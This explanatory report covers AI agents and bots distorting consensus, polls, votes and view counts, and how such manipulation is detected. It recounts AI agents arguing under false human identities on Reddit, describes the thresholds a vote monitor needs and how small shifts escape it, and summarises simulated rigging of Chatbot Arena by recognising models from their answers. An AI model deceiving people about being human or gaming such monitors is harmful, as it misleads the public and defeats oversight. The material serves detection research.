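To measure consensus, Chen and colleagues converted each final sentence into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and averaged the similarity between every pair. A score of 1 would mean that all the sentences matched.

| AI players | Human players | Consensus at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 |
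| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 |

The researchers divide these results into three regimes. With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group, and the agents seemed to adapt to the humans, although three agents are too few to be sure. With eight or twelve, agreement fell. The humans moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure more than the agents moved towards the humans' way, but neither side adapted fully. With 18 agents, the group again agreed strongly, this time on the agents' way of describing the figure.

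The descriptions also changed. The lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, while words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" dominated in the group with 18. The two groups had nearly identical consensus scores, so someone who looked only at those would have missed the difference.

It is hardly surprising that 18 players out of 24 got their way. The result for eight agents is more interesting, and it is also easy to misread. Chen and colleagues write that agents making up a third of the group contributed 60.7% of the final words. This is not a plain percentage of words. For each word that lasted to the end, they counted how often agents and humans had used it in its first three rounds, and divided each count by that side's share of the group:

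score = (A / a) / (A / a + H / h)

Here A and H are the numbers of early uses by agents and by humans, and a and h are their shares of the players. A score of 50% means that the average agent used the word as often as the average human. The average score across the lasting words, weighted by how often players used them, was 60.7%, which means the average agent contributed about one and a half times as much as the average human. Agents made roughly 44% of the early uses, which is less than half but more than their one-third share of the players.

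Chen and colleagues also scored ideas, by grouping sentences with similar meanings. The eight agents scored about 36% on this measure (calculated from the ratios in the paper), so each contributed less than an average human. When agents made up a third of the group, they had an outsized effect on the wording and a smaller effect on the ideas, and they left the group with less agreement than before. When they made up three-quarters of the group, they scored 100% on ideas.

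### Why the agents had so much pull

The eight agents all ran on the same model, so they described the figure in similar ways before anyone had interacted, while the humans' descriptions varied more. The agents also changed their wording less in response to partners, so a human who met several of them over the 40 rounds kept getting much the same description. As a result, the agents behaved a little like a bloc without needing to coordinate secretly.

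Two further experiments, both with eight agents, support this explanation. Telling the agents to stick to their own wording reduced consensus by another 9.6%, but more than doubled their influence on ideas relative to words. Replacing the model with a weaker one from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, brought consensus back up from 0.53 to 0.73 and reduced the agents' influence on ideas relative to words by 23%. The weaker model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so the humans had less to converge on.

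This suggests that more capable agents could have more influence without trying to persuade anyone. But the evidence is thin. Judging by the participant numbers, each row of the table describes a single group of 24. One catchy phrase can spread through a whole group in this game, so two all-human groups might also have ended up quite far apart, and the statistical tests can't rule this out with one group per condition. The human players were students at Chinese universities writing in English, who may have been more willing than native speakers to borrow an agent's phrasing. People are also likely to defend a political opinion more strongly than a description of a tangram.

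The proportions of agents in the game were far higher than the 0.2% of activity that the Zurich accounts produced on r/changemyview. But a single thread or committee can have few participants, and four agents in a group of twelve would make up a third of it.

### What the players believed about their partners

Before the game, Chen and colleagues told the human players that any partner might be a person or an AI, and that there might be no AI players at all. Afterwards, they showed each player nine of that player's exchanges and asked whether each partner had been a human or an AI, allowing "not sure" as an answer. The players also rated how willing they would be to adopt each partner's description.

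Those answers would be enough to calculate a detection rate and a false alarm rate, since the researchers knew who every partner was, but they reported neither. They also asked players how well they thought they could tell humans from AI, but did not analyse the answers.

Chen and colleagues did report that players were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI. The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale, after adjusting for how similar the two descriptions were and how close the partner's was to the group norm. They see this as a protective tendency that would not work against hidden agents. That is plausible, but players rated their willingness and judged whether the partner was an AI at the same time, so some may have labelled a description "AI" because they disliked it.

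The pattern reversed in the group with 18 agents, where players were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. That group had only six humans, so the reversal could easily be peculiar to them. They also agreed less with the group's final description than players in the group with three agents did. They were somewhat more inclined to say that AI had led the group, but this difference could be due to chance. People may therefore sense that a group has reached a result they didn't want, even if they can't tell which members caused it.

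### Humans taken for bots

Once people know agents may be present, they can doubt real participants. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). Dating forums already have this problem. The Reddit threads *RealityTest* collected include "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me" and "Looked like a bot, talked like a bot, but was not a bot".

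Elmas studied suspicion on a large scale using the query logs of the bot detector Botometer, which recorded each time somebody looked up a Twitter account. After removing bulk searches by researchers and software, Elmas was left with about 1.2 million checks of 835,000 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023.

The accounts people checked on Botometer mostly did not fit the popular image of a bot. The typical checked account was nearly four years old, about twice the age of a typical active account, and had four times as many followers. Automatically generated usernames, a name followed by a long string of digits, were only slightly more common among checked accounts (9.6%) than among active accounts (8.8%). People often checked accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions, but rarely checked K-pop fan accounts, although these post often and repetitively. This may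 be because people suspect accounts more for what they advocate than for how they behave, or because Botometer's mostly English-speaking users seldom came across K-pop fans.

Some of this suspicion was well founded. Elmas looked separately at 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. By August 2026, Twitter (now X) had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts overall. The gap remained after adjusting for followers, political content and other differences. But platforms suspend accounts for many reasons, so a suspension doesn't prove that software was running the account.

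Crowds were less reliable when judging people in arguments. Among accounts that many people checked, those that mostly replied to others had a median bot score of 0.48 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (bot), compared with 0.67 for those that mostly reposted. Elmas suggests that people who check a combative opponent are usually checking a human. However, a score of 0.48 is closer to "unclear", and Botometer itself makes many mistakes. Some cases were clearer. For example, an academic whom 36 people checked in one day scored only 0.11.

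Checking whether an account is a bot is private and doesn't harm its owner, unlike a public accusation. Elmas cites research by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that people in political discussions on Twitter increasingly called others bots to discredit and dehumanise them.

Such accusations can also discredit an entire vote or rating. In October 2022, Elon Musk asked his Twitter followers to vote on a peace proposal for Ukraine. When the vote turned decisively against it, he blamed a "bot attack". Elmas found a burst of checks on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts later that month. Anyone who dislikes the result of an online poll can make the same claim, and outsiders cannot test that claim if the poll publishes only its totals.

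### When agents are present but change little

Failing to recognise an agent doesn't harm a group's decision if the agent has no influence on it. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this sceptical view.

Starting in April 2025, researchers gave Reddit awards, small badges costing about a dollar each, to relatively inexperienced users in 12 communities. Some awards came from an account that looked like an ordinary person's, and others from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". A short message with each award either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received nothing.

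Over the next 12 hours, award recipients were no more active than the control group, and those who had won a labelled bot's lottery wrote less. Recipients of moral praise from an apparent human got more votes on their later contributions, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Oda and colleagues did not apply this correction to the lottery result either, so it might also be due to chance. They acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small to detect a weak effect, since it had about 270 users in each of nine conditions and activity varied enormously between users. An earlier, larger study found that anonymous awards encouraged people to contribute.

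The experiment tested a very simple kind of influence, an award with a fixed message of at most 100 characters. The message contained no argument or claim for the recipient to accept, and there was no way to respond to objections. Half of the awards came from an account openly labelled as a bot. The researchers measured how much people wrote, not whether they changed their minds. A null result here is therefore compatible with the deltas that agents earned on r/changemyview, where they wrote tailored arguments under false identities.

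Oda and colleagues considered having GPT-4 write public comments, but gave up because it was extremely difficult to get varied comments that people could believe a human had written. The Zurich team produced such comments at around the same time, using other models, 16 attempts per comment and a human reviewer.

The accounts that appeared human were covert, because the same software ran them and the labelled bot. Recipients were significantly more likely to reply privately to a "human" than to the labelled bot, and most replies were friendly thanks. Many people evidently acted on the label and took its absence to mean they were dealing with a person. Reddit shadow-banned two of the "human" accounts after six months and did not ban the others.

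In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. When all three disagreed with a participant about a factual statement, the participant's opinion moved faster and further than when the agents were divided. The effect was weaker and less consistent for questions of value.

Some participants resisted the agents and explained why. When the three agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often concluded that they were applying coordinated pressure, and held their original view more firmly. Others became suspicious when an agent changed sides without giving a reason. In the search engine experiments, people who noticed a slant still moved with it, but the participants who resisted the agents had identified a source of pressure to resist. They could identify it because they saw several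 agents side by side, which readers of the Zurich comments almost never did.

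## How manipulation came to light on real platforms

Researchers running an experiment know which votes they planted, but on a real platform someone has to discover a covert change before anyone can study it. In most of the well-documented recent cases, a reporter, a specialist or an employee discovered the change using information that ordinary users did not have.

| Case | Signal | Who changed it | How long | Who noticed first | What gave it away | Still unproved |
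| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digg, 2026 | Votes on links | Spammers and other bot operators | Two months | Company staff | Spammers' own posts about the site | How many votes were false |
| Median Strategies, 2026 | Poll results | A recent graduate | Under two weeks | Poll aggregators and a reporter | Missing details about the firm, then a confession | His motive |
| Wedgewood Polls, 2026 | Poll results | The firm's operators | Four months | A poll aggregator | Raw data, then a confession | Their motive |
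| The Public Sentiment Institute, 2026 | Poll results | The firm's analysts | At least one poll | Nobody, until the firm confessed | The firm's review of a large polling error | Whether a candidate's payment influenced them |
| Matryoshka videos, 2026 | View counts on X | A Russian state-backed operation | At least five weeks | Researchers who track the network | The network's familiar format | Effect on voters |
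| Net neutrality comments, 2017 | Comments to a US regulator | Marketing firms, a student and others | Several months | People who found their own names | Comments those people had not written | Who sent 1.6 million of them |

### A site that could not trust its own votes

Kevin Rose started Digg, a site where users vote on links, in 2004. He and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it in 2025 and opened a public test version in January 2026 (PC Gamer, 2026). It closed two months later. 9to5Mac reported that visitors to the site found a letter from the chief executive, Justin Mezzell.

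In Digg's letter *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Mezzell wrote that staff had immediately seen spammers posting that links from Digg still carried weight with Google. Automated accounts arrived within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own detection tools and outside vendors, but it still could not trust that the votes and comments were real.

A large number of bans can't show how many bots are left. Suppose Digg had correctly banned 30,000 bots. If its detection rate was d, the number it missed would be

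30,000 × (1 − d) / d

If the company's 30,000 bans caught 90% of the bots, about 3,300 bots would remain, but if they caught only 50%, another 30,000 would. The company would see the same number of bans either way, so its uncertainty about the remaining votes was reasonable.

A new site is also an easy target because it has few honest votes to dilute the false ones, as was true of the unreviewed items in Fujisaki and Yang's simulation.

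The letter is weaker evidence about what the bots did. Mezzell gave no count of false votes and no example of a ranking that they had changed. He blamed "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" without saying how many were AI agents and how many were simple scripts, or how many of the banned accounts belonged to real people. He also attributed the closure to Digg's struggle to draw users away from established platforms. Digg was laying off staff, which gave it some reason to emphasise a problem that it had not caused.

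### Polls without respondents

People reading a poll have very little to check it against. They probably weren't interviewed, and they can't ask the people who were, because respondents are anonymous. In August 2026 a firm called Median Strategies took advantage of this by publishing results for races in Wisconsin, Nevada and Los Angeles without interviewing anybody.

Median's Wisconsin poll gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley in the Democratic primary for governor. Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Even an error this large was not an obvious sign of manipulation, because many people already considered Hong the clear favourite and honest polls can also be badly wrong.

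Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass shared a Median poll that put her almost 12 points ahead. The poll was three pages long and had a one-sentence methodology section, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*.

The major poll aggregators, which average polls, had left out the polling firm Median. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that The New York Times and the aggregator FiftyPlusOne could not find out who ran the firm, and that it ignored their questions. Leaving Median out protected the aggregators' averages, but people who saw its poll on social media would not have known that an aggregator had rejected it.

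Median admitted the fraud after a Los Angeles Times reporter started asking questions. The Guardian then used domain registration and other web records to link the firm's website to Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. He said he had run the operation alone, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*.

Automation played a limited part. Prakash said he had used AI to build the website. The pollsters' professional association, AAPOR (2026), said that the responses "were simply made up" and that nobody had answered any survey questions. That leaves open whether a person or a program invented the numbers, and there is no evidence that an AI agent ran the firm. Fake polls also predate AI tools. The poll analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026) recalls that a firm called Research 2000 faked a daily tracking poll for more than a year before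 anyone caught it. He argues that AI has now made it trivial to fabricate the paperwork and detailed tables that make a poll look professional.

### The firm that answered the questions

After the Median case, Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that a fraudulent firm could have invented plausible answers to her questions, as one firm already had.

Wedgewood Polls had appeared in June with a poll of a Senate primary in Louisiana. In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) say they asked who ran the firm and reviewed its stated methods. Wedgewood gave them two names, and they confirmed that one of the two had worked in polling. According to Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, Wedgewood also answered questions from The New York Times about how it drew its samples, contacted people, weighted the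 results and paid for its work. The head of data science at another aggregator donated his own money towards a Wedgewood poll in Nebraska, the only one the firm later described as genuine.

The checks that stopped Median failed against Wedgewood, a firm willing to lie in more detail. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the Times cited about 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October.

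On October 15, Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne raw survey data. Five days later, FiftyPlusOne asked the firm to comment on its investigation, which had found apparent discrepancies in the numbers. Wedgewood responded by confessing publicly.

Raw poll data are harder to fake than a poll result. If a firm claims that a candidate leads by 48% to 45%, nobody can tell from those two numbers whether it interviewed anyone. A file of individual answers has to be realistic in many more ways. For example, age, region and party have to be related as they are among real voters, and the answers have to vary about as much as real ones. A capable AI model could probably produce a more convincing file than a careless person would, so a file that looks realistic in these ways doesn't prove that the interviews took place.

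### Votes that a pollster reassigned

The Public Sentiment Institute interviewed real people about Florida's Republican primary for governor, then changed some of their answers. Its analysts thought that Jay Collins was doing suspiciously well and that his support might come from faulty text-message data. They took respondents who had chosen Collins but otherwise resembled supporters of James Fishback, and counted them for Fishback.

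After receiving a tip about undisclosed campaign work, FiftyPlusOne found in public spending records that Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June. The firm released two polls of the race that month without naming a sponsor, and said that no candidate had paid for a third poll, in August. The spending records could not show whether anyone had altered the answers.

The election was a better check. Morris notes that Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback got 10%. The firm then published a review of why it had overestimated Fishback so badly, in which it admitted to reassigning the votes. The respondents had almost no chance of noticing, because a published percentage doesn't show how the firm recorded any one person's answer.

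The election result showed that the poll was wrong, but what the firm's analysts had done came to light only because the firm confessed. The firm also blamed the error partly on overestimating how many young people would vote, an ordinary polling mistake. Without the confession, that mistake could have seemed enough to explain the error.

### What the fake polls changed

Fake polls can affect other signals that people rely on. Within fifteen minutes of Bass sharing the Median poll, the price of a bet that she would win rose from about 63 cents to 65 cents on Kalshi, a prediction market. On Polymarket, another prediction market, roughly 20 accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post. Peoples and colleagues found that a typical trade there had been under $10 in the preceding week.

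That timing has raised suspicions about motive. Both Median and Wedgewood called their frauds social experiments, but FiftyPlusOne suggests that Median may have made up this explanation as an excuse once people asked for its methods. In *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media*, the pollster Evan Roth Smith (2026) writes that many people suspect both firms of trying to profit from prediction markets. Prakash denies having traded. The burst of trading is consistent with his denial, since people who believed the poll would also have rushed to bet on Bass.

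The harm to candidates is similarly hard to prove. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, told her followers that her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her support in single digits. Reporters began calling to ask whether she would leave the race, and she withdrew before the primary. Her account is good evidence that the poll affected her campaign, but we can't tell from it whether she would have stayed in the race without the poll.

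Wedgewood's polls also reached people through AI systems. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a project that tracked how seven AI and search platforms answered voters' questions about 63 competitive races. Wedgewood's polls appeared in answers about 15 of those races. A voter who asked a chatbot and then checked a polling average might have thought she had two independent sources, when both had used the same fabricated poll.

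### Inflated views and invented supporters

In September 2026, AI-made videos of actors and musicians attacking Democrats began to appear on X. Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts like these before the US midterm elections, according to an October 16 Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Bloomberg attributed the work to a state-backed campaign called Matryoshka (Drudge Retort, *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms*, 2026).

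Specialists had spotted the videos a month earlier. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, had collected 16 of them by September 14, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). The videos carried CNN's logo, and at least eight posts had appeared on X on September 11 and 12.

Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* describes the network's method, which combines a one-sentence summary of a false story, tags that draw in news organisations, a fabricated video, and two sets of accounts. The same operation had targeted elections in Sweden and several German states. Researchers who have collected dozens of these posts can recognise another at once, but a user who sees one by chance has nothing to compare it with.

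Detecting a false view count is different from recognising a fake video, because a view count is a single number with no list of viewers. A user can judge it only against the other reactions to the post. That comparison sometimes works. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) describes a video alleging fraud in the 2024 US election that had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. Other posts had more than 100 likes and reposts, nearly all from a bot network. Any user could have noticed the mismatch on the video, but it would disappear if the same operator added replies, which AI models can write cheaply.

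DFRLab found that a Chinese bot network spreading Russian disinformation had boosted the video. Investigators who trace a video to its maker may still not know who inflated its numbers, or whether the two are working together.

An earlier New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Star in April as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), described accounts whose presenters were AI-generated people. An analyst at Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, found nine more on YouTube. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. None of the accounts that the Times reviewed had an AI label. The investigation did not determine who was responsible, and experts could not tell whether a commercial content farm, a foreign government or an experimenter had created the accounts.

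The AI-generated faces also don't show whether a person posted the videos by hand or an AI agent managed dozens of accounts. The follower counts may have been accurate, if real people followed presenters they thought were real. In that case, the accounts misled people about how many Trump supporters were making videos, a number the page doesn't display.

### Comments in other people's names

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million. The comments were public and carried names, so people could search for their own, and some found comments they had never written.

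The New York attorney general's office investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign that broadband companies funded to support the repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to find people willing to put their names to comments, but nearly all of those firms made up the consent. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against the repeal under made-up names. Investigators could not identify who sent another 1.6 million.

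A firm's fake comments were much more likely to be discovered if they used real people's names rather than made-up ones. A real person can find the comment and object, like a non-voter who discovers a ballot recorded in his name. With made-up names, someone has to check the names against another record or look for patterns across all the comments.

The attorney general's office could also demand internal emails, invoices and bank records. It found no evidence that the broadband companies had known about the fraud. An outsider who read the comments could have suspected the companies without being able to tell that their contractors had deceived them too.

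### Alarms that the evidence did not support

Users sometimes suspect manipulation where the data show none. In October 2026, after strikes on data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that they had silenced bots supporting the German party AfD, the British party Reform UK and Trump's MAGA movement. Drudge Retort reproduced one post that quoted Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as saying it was "pretty clear where the bots were coming from".

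If the accounts had depended on those data centres, their activity should have dropped after the strikes. In *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, Graphika, a company that maps online networks, reports that it looked for such a drop and found no notable decline.

This removes the evidence the claim rested on, though it doesn't show that the accounts belonged to genuine supporters, since Russian operators could have run bots from somewhere else. A user who heard the rumour and then saw a quiet hour in her feed may have taken the quiet as confirmation. She would have needed activity figures from before the strikes to know whether the hour was unusual.

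Organisations with access to logs can make this kind of mistake too. In May 2017 the FCC said that a cyberattack had overwhelmed its comment system. Its inspector general concluded the following year that real people had overwhelmed it. The comedian John Oliver had asked viewers of his television show to comment on net neutrality. Thousands of people who respond to the same broadcast can resemble coordinated accounts, because they arrive together and want the same thing. The same docket also contained millions of fake comments.

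### What the discoverers had

The people who investigated these cases relied on different kinds of information and access. Digg's staff had internal access to accounts, which helped them find bots but didn't tell them who controlled each one. Journalists traced Median's website to a person, but it took his confession to confirm that there had been no interviews. FiftyPlusOne had influence as well as expertise, because a new polling firm that wants attention has a reason to answer an aggregator's emails. An ordinary reader who wrote to the same firm would not have had that influence.

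Platforms can share their data on manipulation with outsiders. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks of fake accounts that had targeted that year's US midterms. Its staff had already linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran. Renée DiResta, one of the researchers who received the data, reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets (84%) got no likes.

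Someone without the full data would have been much more likely to see the few successful tweets than the rest, and could have concluded that the networks were popular. DiResta warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact. This also applies to the 2026 view counts, because bots can inflate a count without any more people seeing the video.

Those cases are unusually clear partly because all three polling firms confessed. A more determined operator could have denied everything and left investigators with only a statistical argument.

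### Why known cases cannot give a detection rate

It is tempting to look at these cases and ask how often somebody catches a manipulated signal. But every case on the list is there because somebody did catch it. The detection rate would be

discovered cases / (discovered cases + undiscovered cases)

and nobody knows the second number in the denominator. With six discovered cases, two undiscovered ones would give a rate of 75%, and 594 would give a rate of 1%. The list would look identical.

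This selection problem also distorts what people learn about how manipulation looks. Suppose there are 100 careless operations and 100 careful ones, and investigators catch 30% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. They will know of 32 of the 200 operations (16%), and 30 of those 32 will be careless. Anyone who studied only the known cases would conclude that 94% of manipulators are careless, when the true figure is 50%.

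The same bias affects estimates of how long manipulation lasts. Wedgewood survived for four months and Median for less than two weeks, but an average of the two cannot be applied to firms that are still operating. Voluntary disclosure adds cases that outsiders might never have found. In the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, for example, the researchers themselves informed the moderators. People who run covert campaigns for money or for a government have much less reason to disclose them.

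Searching a platform's records systematically finds cases that nobody has complained about, as researchers have done with fake stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. If two teams search independently, the overlap between their results can also give a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If one team finds a networks, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, then

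estimated total = a × b / m

For example, if the teams find 40 and 30 networks, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams look for the same signs, because they will both find the obvious networks and miss the same subtle ones. The estimate also includes any honest group that both teams wrongly flag.

A more reliable approach is to create manipulation and measure how much of it the platform removes. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies influence campaigns, bought fake engagement on several social networks, so it knew what it had bought. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts the centre identified, the highest rate it had recorded. X and the Russian network VKontakte removed the largest shares, while Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share.

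These detection rates cover engagement bought from commercial sellers, and a government or a skilled private operator may be harder to catch. They also measure the platforms' performance, so they can't show how many users would have noticed. Detection did not always correct the engagement counts, since VKontakte removed many of the fake accounts but left most of the purchased engagement in place.

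## Finding coordinated accounts in the data

A vote, star or review from a covert account can look exactly like an honest one. Often the only sign is how the accounts behave as a group, for example if forty accounts all praised the same ten products within a few weeks. A shopper looking at one product can't see that pattern, but the platform can, and so can an outsider if the platform publishes its records.

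### What monitors compare

Monitors mostly look for accounts that act at the same times, accounts that keep choosing the same targets, and totals that differ from their past pattern. The first two can show which accounts to investigate, but an unusual total shows only that something has changed.

A common way to compare accounts is to score every pair. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, did this for channels on the messaging app Telegram. They counted the posts in each pair of channels that matched in wording, meaning, links or timing, and then adjusted for how much the two channels posted:

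score = matches / √(posts by A × posts by B)

Two news channels with 3,000 posts each and 300 matches would score 0.1, while two small campaign channels with 200 posts each and 56 matches would score 0.28. Adjusting for channel size matters because news channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts. In early tests without the adjustment, large ordinary channels ranked above the campaign.

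Honest accounts also act at the same time. In the Telegram data, one in ten forwarded posts was forwarded within about two minutes of appearing. A monitor therefore needs more than one coincidence as evidence of coordination.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is a site where programmers publish software in project pages called repositories. Users can star a repository, and many people look at the number of stars when deciding whether to trust software. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of at least 50. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a repository with 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. The repository looked like a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency.

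He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout to find such stars. It uses a public archive of GitHub activity, which includes 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Each star's record includes the account, the repository and the time.

StarScout first looks for throwaway accounts, which have starred one repository and taken at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. An honest newcomer might do that too, so the tool ignores these accounts unless at least 50 of the repository's stars look suspicious.

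StarScout then looks for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories around the same time. A group counts if it has at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and if each repository received stars from at least half of the accounts within a 30-day period, which can differ between repositories. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used to find fake Likes. CopyCatch starts from one repository, then adjusts the time window and enlarges the group step by step, but it can miss groups.

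Both searches are based on the premise that a seller has to deliver on time. The seller can use new accounts once, which leaves many nearly empty accounts, or reuse accounts, which leaves a pattern of shared customers.

The two searches found about 6 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of the repositories' owners had probably not bought any, because fake accounts also star popular projects, perhaps to look normal. StarScout therefore keeps only repositories that had more than 50 suspected stars in one month, making up over half of that month's stars and over 10% of the all-time total. This left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

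### How well the star detector works

He and colleagues measured StarScout's detection rate on a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). These rates are good, but they could be much lower for better-hidden campaigns.

Errors in the other direction are harder to measure because nobody can confirm that a star is fake by looking at it. He et al. instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts were gone from GitHub by January 2025.

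| Group | Repositories gone | Accounts gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random comparison | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Flagged, before the final filter | 70.1% | 18.8% |
| Flagged, after the final filter | 90.4% | 57.1% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many flags were correct. If wrongly flagged repositories disappear at the ordinary rate of 5%, at least 90% of the flags must have been correct to produce the 90.4% disappearance rate in the table, even if every correctly flagged repository disappeared. The same calculation for accounts gives at least 55%.

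The assumption may be too generous, though, because many of the deleted repositories had names that advertised pirated software or game cheats, and GitHub might have removed those even if their stars were real.

About 15% of the flagged accounts looked fairly realistic, with code and repositories of their own. When the researchers checked a sample of these by hand, they sometimes couldn't tell whether an account was genuine. They warn that StarScout's evidence is not enough to punish anyone. Even if it were right about 99% of repositories, it would wrongly accuse about 180. GitHub can check private information, such as internet addresses, that the researchers could not see.

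At the peak in July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake star campaign. The fake stars attracted some real ones, as planted votes did on Reddit, but not for long. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative.

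### How many votes a monitor needs

GitHub records who gave each star, but many polls publish only a total, so someone monitoring them can do little more than check whether that total is surprising.

Suppose that honest votes on a question always split 50–50, and somebody adds false "yes" votes. A monitor raises an alarm if the "yes" share is too high. It should raise a false alarm on 5% of honest polls and catch 80% of altered ones, a proportion that statisticians call the test's power. With n votes, chance alone moves the share by a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. The alarm threshold has to sit 1.645 standard deviations above 50% to keep false alarms at 5%, and the altered share has to sit another 0.842 above the threshold to be caught 80% of the time. For a shift of size δ, this gives

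n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 / δ)²

Detecting a 5-point shift (δ = 0.05) takes about 620 votes, and detecting a 1-point shift takes about 15,500. The number of votes needed is proportional to 1/δ², so a shift one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many.

Moving the share by one point requires 2% of the votes to be false. In a poll with 5,000 votes, that is 100 false votes, and the monitor would catch them about 41% of the time.

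A 5% false alarm rate is also too high for a large site. A site that ran 10,000 honest polls would have 500 false alarms to investigate. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would leave only ten, but detecting a 5-point shift would then take about 1,550 votes instead of 620.

### When honest opinion moves

Real opinion does not stay at 50%. If the honest share drifts from day to day with a standard deviation of τ, the monitor has to allow for that as well as for chance:

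n = 0.25 / ((δ / 2.487)² − τ²)

| Daily drift | Votes to detect 5 points | Votes to detect 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 620 | 15,500 |
| 0.3 points | 630 | 35,000 |
| 1 point | 820 | Impossible |
| 2 points | 57,000 | Impossible |

More votes reduce the effect of chance but not the drift. Once the drift exceeds about 0.4 points, no number of votes in a single day is enough to detect a 1-point shift at these error rates. Watching for several days helps if the manipulation lasts and the drift averages out.

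Sudden events cause worse false alarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected more than a million messages from 195 Telegram channels between March and August 2025. The channels posted 2,122 messages about Gaza or Iran on the busiest day of the spring and 10,201 on June 13, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel. A monitor trained on the spring data would have flagged this increase as extreme, even though the war caused it.

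### Rigged votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

The leaderboard hides models' names to prevent people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated rigged votes using about 1.7 million real past votes, without affecting the live site.

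The models ranked second to fifth each needed between 322 and 1,236 rigged votes to climb one place, and the fifth-ranked model needed 3,127 to reach first. Because the site picks models at random, an attacker would have to go through about 206,000 pairs of answers to get that many chances to vote for it.

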